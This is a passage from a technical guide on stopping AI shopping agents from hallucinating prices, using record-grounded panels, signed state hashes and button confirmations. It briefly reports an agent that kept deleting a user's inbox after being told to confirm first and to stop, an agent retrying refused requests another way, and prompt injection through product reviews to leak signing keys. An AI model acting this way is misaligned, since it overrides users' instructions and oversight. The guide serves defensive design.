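| GPT-4o | 86.2% (62.3%) | 94.7% (23.6%) | 99.5% (99.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 92.1% (81.2%) | 97.3% (18.9%) | 99.9% (93.6%) |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 93.5% (99.4%) | 91.9% (26.7%) | 99.8% (99.4%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.6% (63.9%) | 99.3% (15.3%) | 100% (84.3%) |

Without the replayed state, accuracy ranged from 86.2% to 96.6%, and up to 8.5% of the claims reported something that hadn't happened. Letting the models answer "unknown" mostly made them stop answering. With the replayed state, accuracy was 99.5% to 100%, at 84% to 99% coverage.

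These figures cover only two yes-or-no questions, whether the cart was empty and whether checkout had started. In the trace-aware mode, the prompt contained both answers, so the model mainly had to copy them, and the study graded it against the same replay. GPT-4o still got 0.5% of its answers wrong. All four models are now old, and a current one might make fewer mistakes, but an order summary has more than two values to copy.

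The replay can also be wrong if the log is incomplete. Carvalho and colleagues write that they chose sessions with at least one cart action, but in their summary only 67.6% of the fashion retailer's sessions reached the cart stage, though all of them ended in an order. The shop may have a button that skips the cart, or some events may never have reached the log. In the second case, the replay would show an empty cart for a customer who had filled one.

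The team also ran a user study with 42 people, half of whom read unverified assistant replies and half verified ones. Each person read five shopping situations taken from real sessions, rated the replies on a seven-point scale and judged whether they were factually correct. Verified replies scored higher for trust (4.34 against 3.53) and for understanding the shopper's progress (4.70 against 4.18). The difference in appropriateness ratings was too small to be reliable.

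| Situation | Called the unverified reply correct | Called the verified reply correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified reply wrong about the cart | 0% | 62% |
| Unverified reply wrong about checkout | 71% | 29% |
| Unverified reply wrong about the order | 48% | 62% |
| Unverified reply wrong about cart and checkout | 0% | 76% |
| Both replies correct | 95% | 100% |

In the checkout situation, 71% accepted a reply that wrongly said checkout had started, while only 29% accepted the true one. Carvalho and colleagues attribute this to the accurate summary that made up the rest of the wrong reply. An order message could mislead people in a similar way if it gave the right product, quantity and address but one wrong price.

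In the situation with two errors, about a quarter of shoppers also didn't call the verified reply correct. It told them that their order was complete but that they hadn't started checkout, which matched the log but must have sounded odd. A template that prints database fields one after another can sound odd in the same way, so its wording needs testing on customers.

The percentages are rough because each group had only 21 people, recruited from the researchers' own company and personal networks. The study also compared fixed replies rather than live shopping with the participants' own money.

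Putting the record in the prompt takes little work and needs no new interface. The assistant can answer in the customer's language and handle questions that no template covers, such as whether removing one widget would change the delivery date. The design therefore suits conversation about the order, where a small error rate is tolerable and the customer will see the exact figures later.

### Checking the model's claims before display

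Code can also compare the model's message with the record before the customer sees it. Carvalho and colleagues describe this as the way to deploy their invariants. The model supplies its claims as structured data alongside the message, and a broken invariant triggers a corrected reply. Their results on the 90 sessions cover the prompting modes and don't show how well such a filter works in service.

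Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, tested a check of this kind, called NabaOS. Whenever the agent uses a tool, the surrounding software writes a receipt. It contains:

- an identifier and the name of the tool;
- hashes of the input and the raw output;
- the number of results;
- selected facts from the output, such as names, prices and dates;
- the time and duration of the call;
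- a signature, which here is a code that the software computes with a secret key the model never receives.

The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. In its reply, it labels each claim by source, for example as direct tool output or as an inference, and cites the receipt behind it. The checking software looks up the receipt, verifies the signature, and compares the claimed count and facts with the stored ones. If the model claims that a search found nothing, the receipt must show zero results. If it cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the software treats the tool call as made up.

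Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of them with a planted error. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims that nothing was found, 89.1% of wrong facts and 87.6% of misstated counts. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean replies and added less than 15 milliseconds per reply. The reported overall detection rate of 91% is hard to reconcile with the breakdown, since the six error types were equally common and the rates for all six average about 87%.

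The errors were also artificial. Basu made them by altering correct replies, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and real mistakes may be subtler. Even so, the software missed about one in eight wrong counts. Part of the difficulty seems to be finding the numbers in the text, since comparing them afterwards should be easy. For instance, the software sometimes misread numbers in Chinese replies, which can group them in ten-thousands.

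Basu says that changing the result count on a receipt would invalidate its signature, but the printed formula for the signature leaves out both the count and the selected facts. The formula does include the hash of the raw output, so anyone who kept that output could recompute both. A shop copying the design should sign every field that its checker relies on.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) puts the check in the program that displays the text. The model attaches a record identifier to each number it writes. The display program looks up the record and compares its value with the model's number under a stated rule, such as requiring an exact match or allowing rounding. The program marks numbers that pass as "verified" and still displays numbers without an identifier, but leaves them unmarked.

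The model therefore can't mark its own numbers as verified, but the scheme depends on customers noticing when a mark is missing. A number can also be marked when the sentence containing it is wrong. If the assistant writes "Your total is 25.00" but attaches the record for the unit price, which is 25.00, the number matches and is marked. Once the model has to identify a record for every number, a developer could have it write a placeholder such as {total} instead, which code fills in. This removes copying errors, though the model can still choose {unit_price} where {total} belongs.

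Some checkers are themselves language models that compare a reply with the text a tool printed. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. One search tool printed "Found 20 document(s)" for the year 1920 because it returned at most 20, although 4,772 documents matched. Jeffries gave three model-based checkers false answers that relied on incomplete tool text like this, and they accepted the answers in all 90 judgements. When the tool text included the missing information, they rejected the same answers all 90 times.

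The experiment used a single archive whose faults Jeffries already knew, but a cart tool could easily have the same flaw. If it prints only the first 10 lines of a 12-line order, the assistant and a checker can agree on an order that leaves out two products. A NabaOS receipt wouldn't help if the tool passed on only those 10 lines, because the receipt would record a count of 10.

Claim checking suits conversations that mention many values in unpredictable ways. It keeps the assistant's answers fluent and can stop a wrong price before the customer reads it. But every checker has to find the claims before it can check them, and a customer about to pay needs certainty about a few known fields.

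### Letting code show the values

For those fields, the safest design is the one in the procedure above, where the model doesn't write the values. GoCardless, a British bank-payment company, has built a version of it. Its *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes the first live use, in September 2026, when donors to the food-bank charity Trussell could set up a regular donation by chatting with an agent. The test was part of a programme run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator.

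The agent answers the donor's questions and, when the donor is ready, calls a tool that opens a secure GoCardless form inside the chat window. The donor enters and confirms their name, address and account number in the form, and also approves any one-off payment in their own banking app. GoCardless's *What we learned building the UK’s first agentic bank payment* (2026) explains that the agent receives only status updates such as "payer confirmed". The amount is tied to the product or checkout option before the conversation starts, and GoCardless's own systems report whether the payment was set up.

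Two access tokens (temporary digital keys) keep the parts separate. One identifies the business to GoCardless and stays on the business's side, out of the agent's input. The other covers a single payer's session, and only the form receives it. If either token is missing or invalid, the process stops.

GoCardless had its staff try to break the demonstration in almost 400 conversations, and reports that the agent declined each improper request or steered the conversation back to donations. The company is describing its own product, and it gives no error rates or comparison with another design. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

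A donation is also simpler than a shopping cart. A fixed amount works for "10 pounds a month", but a customer may change a widget order several times during the chat, so a shop's form would have to load the latest staged order each time it opens.

The form relies on MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool display its own interface in a chat. According to the Model Context Protocol project's documentation, a tool's result can include text for the model and separate structured data for the interface. The widget shop could send the model "Order 7731 is ready for review" and send the 54.00 only to the interface. The documented purpose of this split is to save space in the model's input, but the split also removes one chance for the model to miscopy the total.

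Code-rendered values have practical drawbacks. Someone must write a template for each kind of transaction and each language, and the chat program has to support the panel. GoCardless's form currently doesn't work in voice-only channels, so businesses using them have to send a payment link by another route. A template also can't show why the tax is 4.00. The model can still explain this in the conversation, as long as the customer approves the figures only in the panel.

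### When the read itself is wrong

A template copies the record exactly, so if the record is wrong or out of date, the panel will be too. Large systems often keep a primary database, which takes all changes, and replicas, which receive the changes a little later and handle much of the reading. Suppose the customer changes the order from three widgets to two and the server immediately reads it back from a replica. The panel may still show three widgets and a total of 81.00. If the order is new, the replica may not have it at all.

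The read-back should use the primary database, because a replica may return an older copy of the order. One extra read per order is a small load, even for a busy shop. If the server can't read from the primary, it can number each version of the order and reject any copy older than the version it has just saved.

A cache causes a similar problem. It keeps recent query results in fast memory, perhaps for five minutes, to avoid repeating the queries. If the widget's price has just risen from 20.50 to 25.00, a cached read-back with 8% tax shows 44.28 for an order that now costs 54.00. Validation won't catch the error if it uses the same cache, because it will also use the old price. The read-back and validation should both bypass the cache for prices, stock and the staged order.

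Passing the suspicious value to a model for a second opinion offers little protection. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models plausible but wrong results from web search, a code-running tool and a helper model. On average, the models adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. Sometimes a model questioned the result or stated the right answer in its reasoning. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, 18.6% of replies were misleading when the tool returned an outdated or expired result marked "ok". Code can check whether a price is outdated by comparing version numbers, without judging whether the price looks plausible.

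The read can also return a real, current record that belongs to someone else. In Jeffries' archive, documents and scanned pages were numbered separately, and all but two of the 17,807 document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. When an agent used a document number to request a scan, the server reported success and returned the wrong page. Clearer labels barely helped, and even when the tool text marked the number as a document number, 94% of the answers made an unsupported claim, usually by presenting it as a scan number. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so the problem isn't limited to older models.

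In a shop, 7731 might be both an order number and a customer number. Prefixes, as in ORD-7731 and CUS-7731, let code reject the wrong kind. The database query should also filter by the logged-in customer, so that it returns nothing if order 7731 belongs to someone else. A cache that stores a finished panel under a general label such as "current order" can show one customer's address to another.

An incomplete read is easier to miss because every value shown is correct. If the panel displays only 10 lines of a 12-line order, the customer may approve two products they haven't seen. The code should compare the number of displayed lines with the number in the staged order, and check that the lines, tax and any delivery charge add up to the total.

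Finally, the assistant can contradict a correct panel. For example, the customer might read "That comes to 45.00" in the chat and 54.00 in the panel beside it. Many participants in Carvalho and colleagues' study accepted a wrong statement in an otherwise accurate message, but they saw no panel, so the study can't show which figure people would believe. The shop can avoid the conflict by replacing the assistant's message with a fixed sentence, such as "Please check your order below", whenever the panel opens. Searching the message for amounts that differ from the staged order is a weaker remedy, since a search for digits would miss "forty-five dollars". Neither remedy removes a wrong price from earlier in the chat. If code finds one, the panel can add a line in fixed wording: "The price mentioned earlier was wrong. The total is 54.00 USD."

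## Computing and signing the state hash

The panel shows order 7731 as it stood at one moment, but the server may execute the order several minutes later. In between, the model can make more tool calls and the shop's staff can change the catalogue. The server therefore computes a state hash when it creates the panel and again just before execution, and a difference between the two shows that something has changed.

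### What a hash does

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, which programs usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f). The same text always gives the same hash, but even a small change, such as from "54.00" to "54.01", gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody has published two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so if two hashes match, the texts are the same for all practical purposes.

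The server could also keep the full text of the order and compare that. A hash is easier to handle because it is short enough to attach to a confirmation, write in a log or send to another company.

### Building the hash for the widget order

The shop's server works in five steps:

1. Code reads the staged order and the records behind it from the primary database. The panel should use the same read. With two separate reads, a price change between them could put one total in the panel and another in the hash.
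2. It adds an expiry time and a nonce, which is a random value that the server uses only once.
3. It writes everything in canonical form, so that the same data always give the same text.
4. It applies SHA-256 to that text.
5. It signs the hash with a secret key.

For order 7731, step 3 gives the following text. Amounts are in cents, and the line breaks are only there to fit the page:

```
{"action":"purchase","address":{"id":"ADR-12","version":3},
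"card":"CARD-1","currency":"USD","expires":"2026-10-07T15:10:00Z",
"items":[{"code":"W-117","price":2500,"quantity":2,"version":8}],
"nonce":"9f2c61d07be84a35c1d8f0367ab25e94","order":"ORD-7731",
"payee":"SHOP-1","reservation":"RES-90","tax":400,"total":5400,
"user":"CUS-204"}
```

ADR-12 is the customer's saved home address, and RES-90 is the reservation that holds two widgets for this order. Each version number goes up by one whenever somebody changes the record. Step 4 then gives:

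```
state hash: <64 hexadecimal characters>
```

Before execution, the server rebuilds the text from the current records, using the nonce and expiry time it saved the first time. Suppose the widget's price has since risen to 27.00. The staged order still contains 2500, but the catalogue entry is now version 9 instead of 8, so the new hash doesn't match. Extending the expiry time would also change the hash, because the expiry time is part of the text.

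### Choosing the fields

A hash can't reveal a change to a field that the server left out of the hashed text. Suppose the text omits the delivery address. The customer confirms two widgets for delivery to their home, then mentions their old flat in the chat. The model misreads this and changes the delivery address to ADR-7, the old flat. The products, quantities and total are the same, so the hash still matches, and the shop sends the widgets to the wrong address.

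Because the text includes the address reference, the switch to ADR-7 changes the hash. Editing the street name stored under ADR-12 would leave the reference unchanged, so the text also includes the address version, which changes when the address is edited.

| Field | Change that the hash would miss without it |
|---|---|
| Action | An approved purchase of 54.00 becomes a refund of 54.00 |
| Total | 54.00 becomes 540.00 |
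| Currency | 5400 cents become 5,400 yen |
| Payee | The 54.00 goes to another merchant |
| Product code | Another product at 25.00 replaces the widget |
| Quantity | The customer gets one widget for the price of two |
| Address reference and version | The parcel goes to the old flat |
| Card | The shop charges a different saved card |
| User | One customer's confirmation approves another customer's order |
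| Catalogue version | The shop changes what W-117 is, at the same price |

Versions also catch changes that don't alter any value in the order. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a paper on checking what agents do after an approval, ties each approval to the current state of the task, an expiry time and one particular request, among other things. In its accounting example, someone approves the payment of invoice 4711, and the company then blocks the vendor. The invoice still has the same amount and payee, but the old approval no longer authorises the payment. Including the version of the vendor's record in a state hash would have the same effect.

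To account for stock, the text contains the reservation number. When a reservation lapses, the server removes its number from the order, and the hash changes. The catalogue entry omits the stock count because otherwise every sale to another customer would raise the entry's version and void this customer's confirmation.

Existing designs vary in how much of the transaction the hash or signature covers. Matuszak (2026), in *The guardrails that keep AI payment agents from hallucinating transactions*, describes a payment agent whose backend hashes only the amount, recipient and currency. Those fields cover most of what matters in a bank transfer, but in a shop the model could replace the widgets with any other goods costing 54.00 without changing the hash. Under UCP, the shop signs the complete checkout except for one field reserved for signatures and other proofs, so the signature fails if a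 program drops a field it doesn't recognise.

Hashing the entire state avoids forgotten fields, but the customer would have to confirm again even if the only change were harmless, such as a new delivery estimate or loyalty balance. Customers who have to confirm repeatedly may stop reading the panel. A reasonable minimum is to hash every value in the panel, plus the user, the action and the versions of the records behind the order.

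It is easy to omit a field that needs protection. AP2, the Agentic Payment Protocol, is a standard for payments that agents make for people. The sample order in its *Checkout Mandate* lists the merchant, a pair of trainers, the price and a shipping policy, but no delivery address. The sample is only an illustration, and AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to other standards, but a developer who copied it would leave the address unprotected.

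### Writing the same order the same way

Programs can write the same data in many ways. Any program that reads JSON would treat these two texts as equal, but SHA-256 gives them different hashes:

```
{"total": 5400.0, "currency": "USD"}
{"currency":"USD","total":5400}
```

The first has extra spaces, a different field order and an unnecessary decimal. Without a canonical form, a software update that changed how the server prints numbers could make it reject unchanged orders.

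A home-made format can cause the opposite problem, where different orders give the same text. If a developer joins the product code and the quantity, an order for two of W-117 becomes "W-1172", and so does an order for 72 of W-11. JSON avoids this by marking where each value begins and ends.

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, set out a canonical form for JSON, also known as RFC 8785. It isn't an official internet standard, but UCP requires it for signed checkouts. The main rules are:

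- Sort the fields of each object by name, including objects inside other objects.
- Leave out all spaces and line breaks between the parts.
- Write numbers as JavaScript does, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002.
- Encode the result as UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes.

Applied to the two short texts above, these rules give the second one both times.

Some differences remain after JCS. It preserves the sequence of list items, because the sequence can matter. If the database returns the lines of a two-product order in a different sequence the second time, the hash changes, so the server should sort the lines by product code before applying JCS. JCS also produces different texts for an order with "discount" set to null and an order with no discount field.

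Text in quotation marks stays as it is, so if a shop stores amounts as text, "54.00" and "54.0" give different hashes. The letter "é" can be stored as one character or as a plain "e" followed by an accent mark, and the two forms look identical on screen but hash differently. Using a reference such as ADR-12 avoids the accent problem by keeping names and streets out of the text. Dates can also change when a program reads them and writes them out again. In an example from Rundgren and colleagues, "2019-01-28T07:45:10Z" can come back as "2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z". The server should therefore keep the expiry time as text while it builds the hash.

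JCS forbids repeated field names, and the server should reject them before hashing because programs may interpret them differently. Given `{"total":5400,"total":4500}`, one program may use the first total and another the last.

Large whole numbers carry a more serious risk because JCS, like JavaScript, stores every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, with 53 bits for the significant digits. This format can hold every whole number up to 2^53 (9007199254740992), but the program rounds the next one, 9007199254740993, down to 9007199254740992. Two bank accounts with those numbers would therefore give the same canonical text, and the hash would not change if the order switched from one account to the other.

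Totals in cents stay below the limit of 2^53, which is about 90 trillion dollars. Identifiers often exceed it, because large systems commonly use numbers of 18 or 19 digits. Cryptocurrency amounts can also exceed it, since ether's smallest unit is a billionth of a billionth of a coin and 0.01 ether is therefore 10^16 units. Rundgren and colleagues require programs to put such numbers in quotation marks, which makes them text and keeps every digit.

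A system doesn't need a canonical form if it keeps the exact bytes it signed. UCP skips the canonical form for ordinary requests because the recipient checks the signature immediately over the same connection. It uses JCS for the records that prove a purchase, since several companies may store them for months and rewrite the JSON along the way. A shop that recomputes the state hash has a more basic reason to use JCS, because it must build a new text from the current records, and that text must match the old one exactly if nothing has changed.

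Neither method guarantees that the readable order matches the text behind the hash. In AP2's sample, the readable version gives the price of the trainers as 199.0, but the encoded order below it decodes to a price of 19900, presumably in cents. The slip is harmless in documentation, but a panel that mixed up the two units would show a price wrong by a factor of 100. Using one read for both the panel and the hash doesn't prevent this, so the code that formats the amounts needs its own tests.

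### Signing with a shared key or a private key

Anyone can compute a SHA-256 hash, so someone who can replace both the order and its hash can make them match. If the hash stays in the shop's database and the model can't write there, ordinary access controls are enough. If the hash passes through the customer's browser, the model's input or another company's system, it needs a message authentication code or digital signature, which only a key holder can produce.

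An HMAC is a code computed from a message and a secret key. With SHA-256, the formula is:

```
HMAC(K, m) = SHA-256((K xor opad) || SHA-256((K xor ipad) || m))
```

Here *m* is the message, which for the widget order is the state hash, and *K* is the key, padded to 64 bytes. The constants ipad and opad are fixed patterns, xor combines two strings bit by bit, and || joins them end to end. The second round of hashing prevents a forgery. If the server instead put the key in front of the message and applied SHA-256 once, an attacker who saw the result could add text to the end of the message and compute a valid code for the longer version without knowing the key.

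The server checks an HMAC by computing it again with the same key. This suits a system where the same software creates and checks the HMAC, such as Basu's tool receipts. But anyone who can check an HMAC can also create one. If the shop charges the customer 81.00 and the customer insists that the order was for 54.00, the HMAC can't settle the dispute, because the customer has no key to check it with and the shop could have created a new HMAC for 81.00 after the dispute began.

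With a public-key signature, the shop signs using a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't create one. If the customer kept the signed order for 54.00, their bank could confirm that the shop had issued it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on signed records of this kind as evidence in disputes. The shop's signature proves only what the shop offered, so the customer's acceptance must be proved separately.

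An HMAC is simpler for one shop that checks its own orders, because it is fast and needs only one key. When a bank, a marketplace or a court may need to check the order, the shop should use a public-key signature.

### Keeping the key away from the model

The signing key belongs on the server that stages the orders or, better, in a separate signing service that uses the key without revealing it. The model must never have the key, so the key cannot be in the prompt, the tool descriptions or any file that a code-running tool can open.

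A model with the key could sign an order it had made up, so a valid signature would no longer show that the values came from the shop's database. The model could also be tricked into revealing the key, for example by an instruction hidden in a product review. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that developers can't prevent such attacks with current agents, and therefore treats every model as a potential attacker.

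A badly designed tool can give the model the same power without revealing the key. If a signing tool accepts any text, the model can send it an order with a total of 45.00 and receive a valid signature. The tool should accept only the order number and read everything else from the database.

The model doesn't need to compute the hash. Without a tool that runs code, it would have to work out 64 hexadecimal characters by itself and would probably produce a plausible but incorrect string. It can safely pass a signed hash from one program to another, because a copying mistake would only make the check fail. Passing the order number instead is simpler.

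### Hashes that reveal their contents

A hash hides a text only if the text is too long and unpredictable to guess. Suppose the shop logs a bare hash of each payment's amount, so that staff can compare amounts without seeing them. There are only a million possible amounts between 0.01 and 10,000.00. Anyone with access to the log can hash them all in about a second on an ordinary computer and see which one matches.

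Adding a few more guessable fields gives little extra protection. Three likely currencies and a thousand likely recipients bring the total to three billion combinations, which a good graphics card can try within seconds. The hash in Matuszak's design covers exactly these fields, and his post doesn't mention adding anything random. The risk depends on who can see the hashes, but logs and messages between companies tend to reach many people.

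The remedy is to add unpredictable data to the text before hashing it. The nonce in the widget order has 128 random bits, so each amount has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible texts, too many to try. The IETF's *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a standard for revealing parts of a signed document, does this for each field separately. One of its examples hashes the country code "JP" together with a random string. Without that string, a reader could find the country by hashing about 250 codes.

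The nonce has to stay hidden from anyone who shouldn't learn the amount. If the shop prints it beside the hash, an attacker can add it to each guess and again has only a million candidates to try.

An order number is a poor substitute for a nonce because sequential numbers are easy to guess, as when 7732 follows 7731. UCP's documentation argues that each checkout's unique number makes the signed text unpredictable, but this is true only if the shop generates those numbers at random. AP2 hashes a checkout that the shop has already signed, so the random part of some signatures can serve as a nonce.

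Signing alone doesn't solve the problem, because anyone with the public key can test guesses against a public-key signature, just as they could against a bare hash. Testing a guess against an HMAC requires the secret key, but a shop that publishes the bare hash next to the HMAC loses this protection.

### What a matching hash does not prove

SHA-256 works on whatever text it receives, including an order with a wrong total of 45.00. A hash taken over a hallucinated value therefore protects that value. It even protects it against correction. If the shop's staff notice the mistake and change the total to 54.00, the hash no longer matches and the server rejects the corrected order until the customer confirms again. (It should, because the customer agreed to 45.00.)

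A signature shows only that the key holder issued the hash. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a specification for signed digital documents from the web standards body W3C, warns that being able to verify a document doesn't make its claims true. In Basu's tests, for example, 1.3% of the claims that his software marked "Fully Verified" were wrong, mostly because the tool had returned wrong data under a valid receipt.

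Matuszak's post, published in July 2026 by The Software House, a software company that sells systems of this kind, makes a much stronger claim: "Hash-based validation makes hallucinations harmless." The post gives no figures on wrong payments. In the design it describes, the backend hashes the amount, recipient and currency before the payment, then checks the hash when the customer confirms, when they enter a one-time passcode and when the payment runs.

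If the model changes a payment from 54.00 to 45.00 after the backend has hashed it, all three checks fail, which blocks the change. But if the model proposes 45.00 from the start, the backend hashes that figure and all three checks pass. They also pass if the customer wants to pay Anna Berg and the model chooses Anna Bergman from the saved payees, because Bergman's account is real and the hash protects whichever payee the model chose.

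The other measures in the post narrow this gap. The backend checks the recipient, the balance and the payment limits, and the model handles only reference keys, not account numbers. These measures block an invented account number, but Anna Bergman can still get through. Elsewhere in the post, Matuszak writes more cautiously that the measures together "minimize" the risk. AP2's documentation also presents firm proof of the user's intent as an answer to hallucination. But a customer who wants two widgets can sign an order for three, and the proof will then record the wrong intention.

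The Software House's claim does hold under certain conditions:

1. Code takes every hashed value from a system of record or directly from the customer, never from the model's text.
2. The hash covers every field that could do harm if it changed.
3. Any change to the order leads to a new hash and a new confirmation, which the model can't give on the customer's behalf.
4. The customer sees the hashed values and notices when the product, quantity or payee isn't the one they wanted.

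Developers can build the first three conditions into the software. The fourth depends on the customer reading the panel, which a hash cannot prove.

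## Asking the user to confirm

Once the widget order is on screen and its state hash is stored, the server needs to find out whether the customer accepts the order. A confirmation is explicit if the customer does something that ordinary code can recognise without interpreting language, such as pressing a button, and the server ties that action to a single state hash.

### From a button press to a confirmation record

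The panel for order 7731 has a button, which carries the order number and the state hash. Pressing it starts this sequence:

1. The customer's browser sends both values directly to the shop's server, together with the customer's login. The model has no part in this exchange.
2. The server checks that the order belongs to this customer, that the hash is the one it stored with the panel, and that the expiry time hasn't passed.
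3. The server writes a confirmation record with the user, the order, the state hash, the time and the method. The record permits one execution of that order before the expiry time.

The model must have no tool that can write a confirmation record. The server can still notify the model once a record is written, so that the conversation can continue.

Some agents operate the customer's own browser and could press the button themselves, so the shop needs a confirmation step that the agent can't perform. It can use a passkey, which is a private key stored on the customer's phone or computer. The customer unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, and the device then signs a server challenge that includes the state hash. The signature also helps in a dispute, because the shop couldn't have produced it. But the device doesn't normally display the order, so the customer still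 relies on the panel to know what they are signing.

A one-time code works on any mobile phone. The server sends a text message such as "2 widgets, 54.00 USD. Code 482913" and stores the code with the state hash, so the code stops working if the order changes. The customer should type the code into a form, not the chat. If they write "I got 482913, but why is it 54?" in the chat, the model could submit the code before answering the question.

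### A "yes" in the chat

A simpler design lets the customer type "yes" and gives the model an ordering tool with a "confirmed" field. Suppose the customer replies, "Yes, if it gets here by Friday," and the delivery date is Monday. The model has to decide whether that counts as acceptance, and if it sets the field to true, the server receives the same value as after an unconditional yes. The value is model output, just like the 45.00, so the model can also set it to true when the customer has refused or hasn't answered. Most of the purchase errors in *ShopSimulator* were of that kind.

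Even a clear "yes" doesn't show which version of the order the customer accepted. The customer may say "yes" to two widgets for 54.00 just as the model changes the order to three for 81.00.

Telling the model to wait for approval is not reliable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

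In a channel with only text, the server can require an exact reply, such as "ORDER 7731-K4", where K4 is a random code for this version of the order. The server can check the reply for an exact match before the model reads it. Any other reply, including "yes", leaves the order unconfirmed.

A refusal also needs to reach the server. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee had refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. "Cancel" should therefore void the staged order, and if the model stages a similar one soon after, the new panel should show that the earlier order was cancelled.

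### A poor and a good confirmation

A poor confirmation of the widget order might look like this:

```
Your widget order is ready! The total is 45.00.
Allow this action?
[Allow]   [Always allow]
```

Even a careful customer can't catch a wrong quantity or address, because the prompt shows neither. The total comes from the model, and the second button makes it easy to stop checking altogether. Such prompts are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, and that some contain only the question "Allow this action?"

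A better version uses the system's record:

```
You wrote: "Please reorder two widgets"

2 x Widget (W-117)
Deliver to: Home, 14 Mill Lane
Total: 54.00 USD (2 x 25.00, plus 4.00 tax)
Card: ending 4417

The price mentioned earlier was wrong. The total is 54.00 USD.

[Order 2 widgets for 54.00 USD]   [Change]   [Cancel]
```

The product and quantity come first because only the customer knows whether they are right, while code has already checked the total. The button repeats the quantity and total for customers who skip straight to it. Code copies the customer's words from the chat log because a model that misread "two" as "three" could repeat the mistake in a summary.

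The same risk applies to marking differences between the order and the request. Ordinary code can't reliably extract the quantity from a free-text message, and a model that misread the message would probably find no difference. Quoting the request lets the customer compare it with the order. Code can mark differences between two records, such as a new delivery address or a quantity that differs from the last order. If the price rises to 27.00 before execution and the shop has to ask again, the new panel should highlight "Total: 58.32 USD (was 54.00)" so the customer doesn't have to search for the change.

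An experiment supports showing both the exact values and the original request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each approve or refuse 12 actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file containing the raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

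| Prompt | Wrong actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact values added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Original request and full event log also added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the outcome | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the relevant facts. Organising those facts may have helped further, but with 20 people per prompt, the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points between the last two versions could be due to chance. People took about twice as long with the better prompts and refused slightly more legitimate actions. A wrong quantity is easier to spot than a forbidden file, so a shop might do better than these figures. But half the requests in the experiment were bad, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than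 customers who almost always see correct orders.

### When to ask

A shop needs to ask often enough that it doesn't buy things its customers didn't approve, but not so often that they stop paying attention. Whether to ask depends mainly on the amount, whether the customer can reverse the purchase, and whether the payee or address is new. Reversibility often matters more than the amount. A customer can usually return 54.00 worth of widgets, but may never recover a 54.00 bank transfer to a stranger.

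Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, to play shoppers with given profiles and decide how far an agent could go without asking. In the most favourable cases, where the purchase suited the shopper, was refundable and available, and had a normal price, participants still didn't let the agent buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgements. In 33 of those 37, they wanted the agent to ask first. Asking is therefore a sensible default for purchases, at least until a customer chooses otherwise.

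When the team also told 16 models to just buy the best match, the models held back on only 17% of final-sale clothing purchases and 10% of non-refundable hotel bookings. They almost never bought an item priced 20% above an explicit budget. The shop should use code to enforce the rules for when to ask the user to confirm, so that a permissive instruction to the model can't weaken them.

A workable set of rules for the widget shop would be:

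- Always ask if the payee, delivery address or card is new.
- Always ask if the customer can't return the item.
- Always ask above a set amount, and count all orders that day towards it. Otherwise ten orders of 45.00 would pass under a limit of 50.00.
- Skip the question only for a small, returnable repeat order, and only if the customer has authorised such orders in advance.

Software can also request confirmation only when the product information does not answer the shopper's known concern, such as whether a shoe is wide enough. Shimizu and colleagues used a second model to check this. The check led to 181 confirmation requests, compared with 657 under a policy of always asking, and stopped every automatic purchase in which the information was inadequate. However, the researchers had built the test cases around inadequate information, and the check did not cover price or returns.

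People disagreed a great deal about when to allow automatic purchases. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's judgements predicted whether that person would allow automatic purchase in other cases, with a median accuracy of 79%. Customers should therefore be able to set their own limits, though many may not want to decide in advance. In Yan's experiment, 35 people wrote standing rules for an agent, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

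For a longer task, asking the user a question early can save work. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred confirmations during the task to a single one at the end, and the largest time savings came when the agent had made a mistake early. The widget shop could ask the customer to pick between two similar widgets before working out delivery and tax, but only the final confirmation would carry the state hash.

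### Confirming by voice

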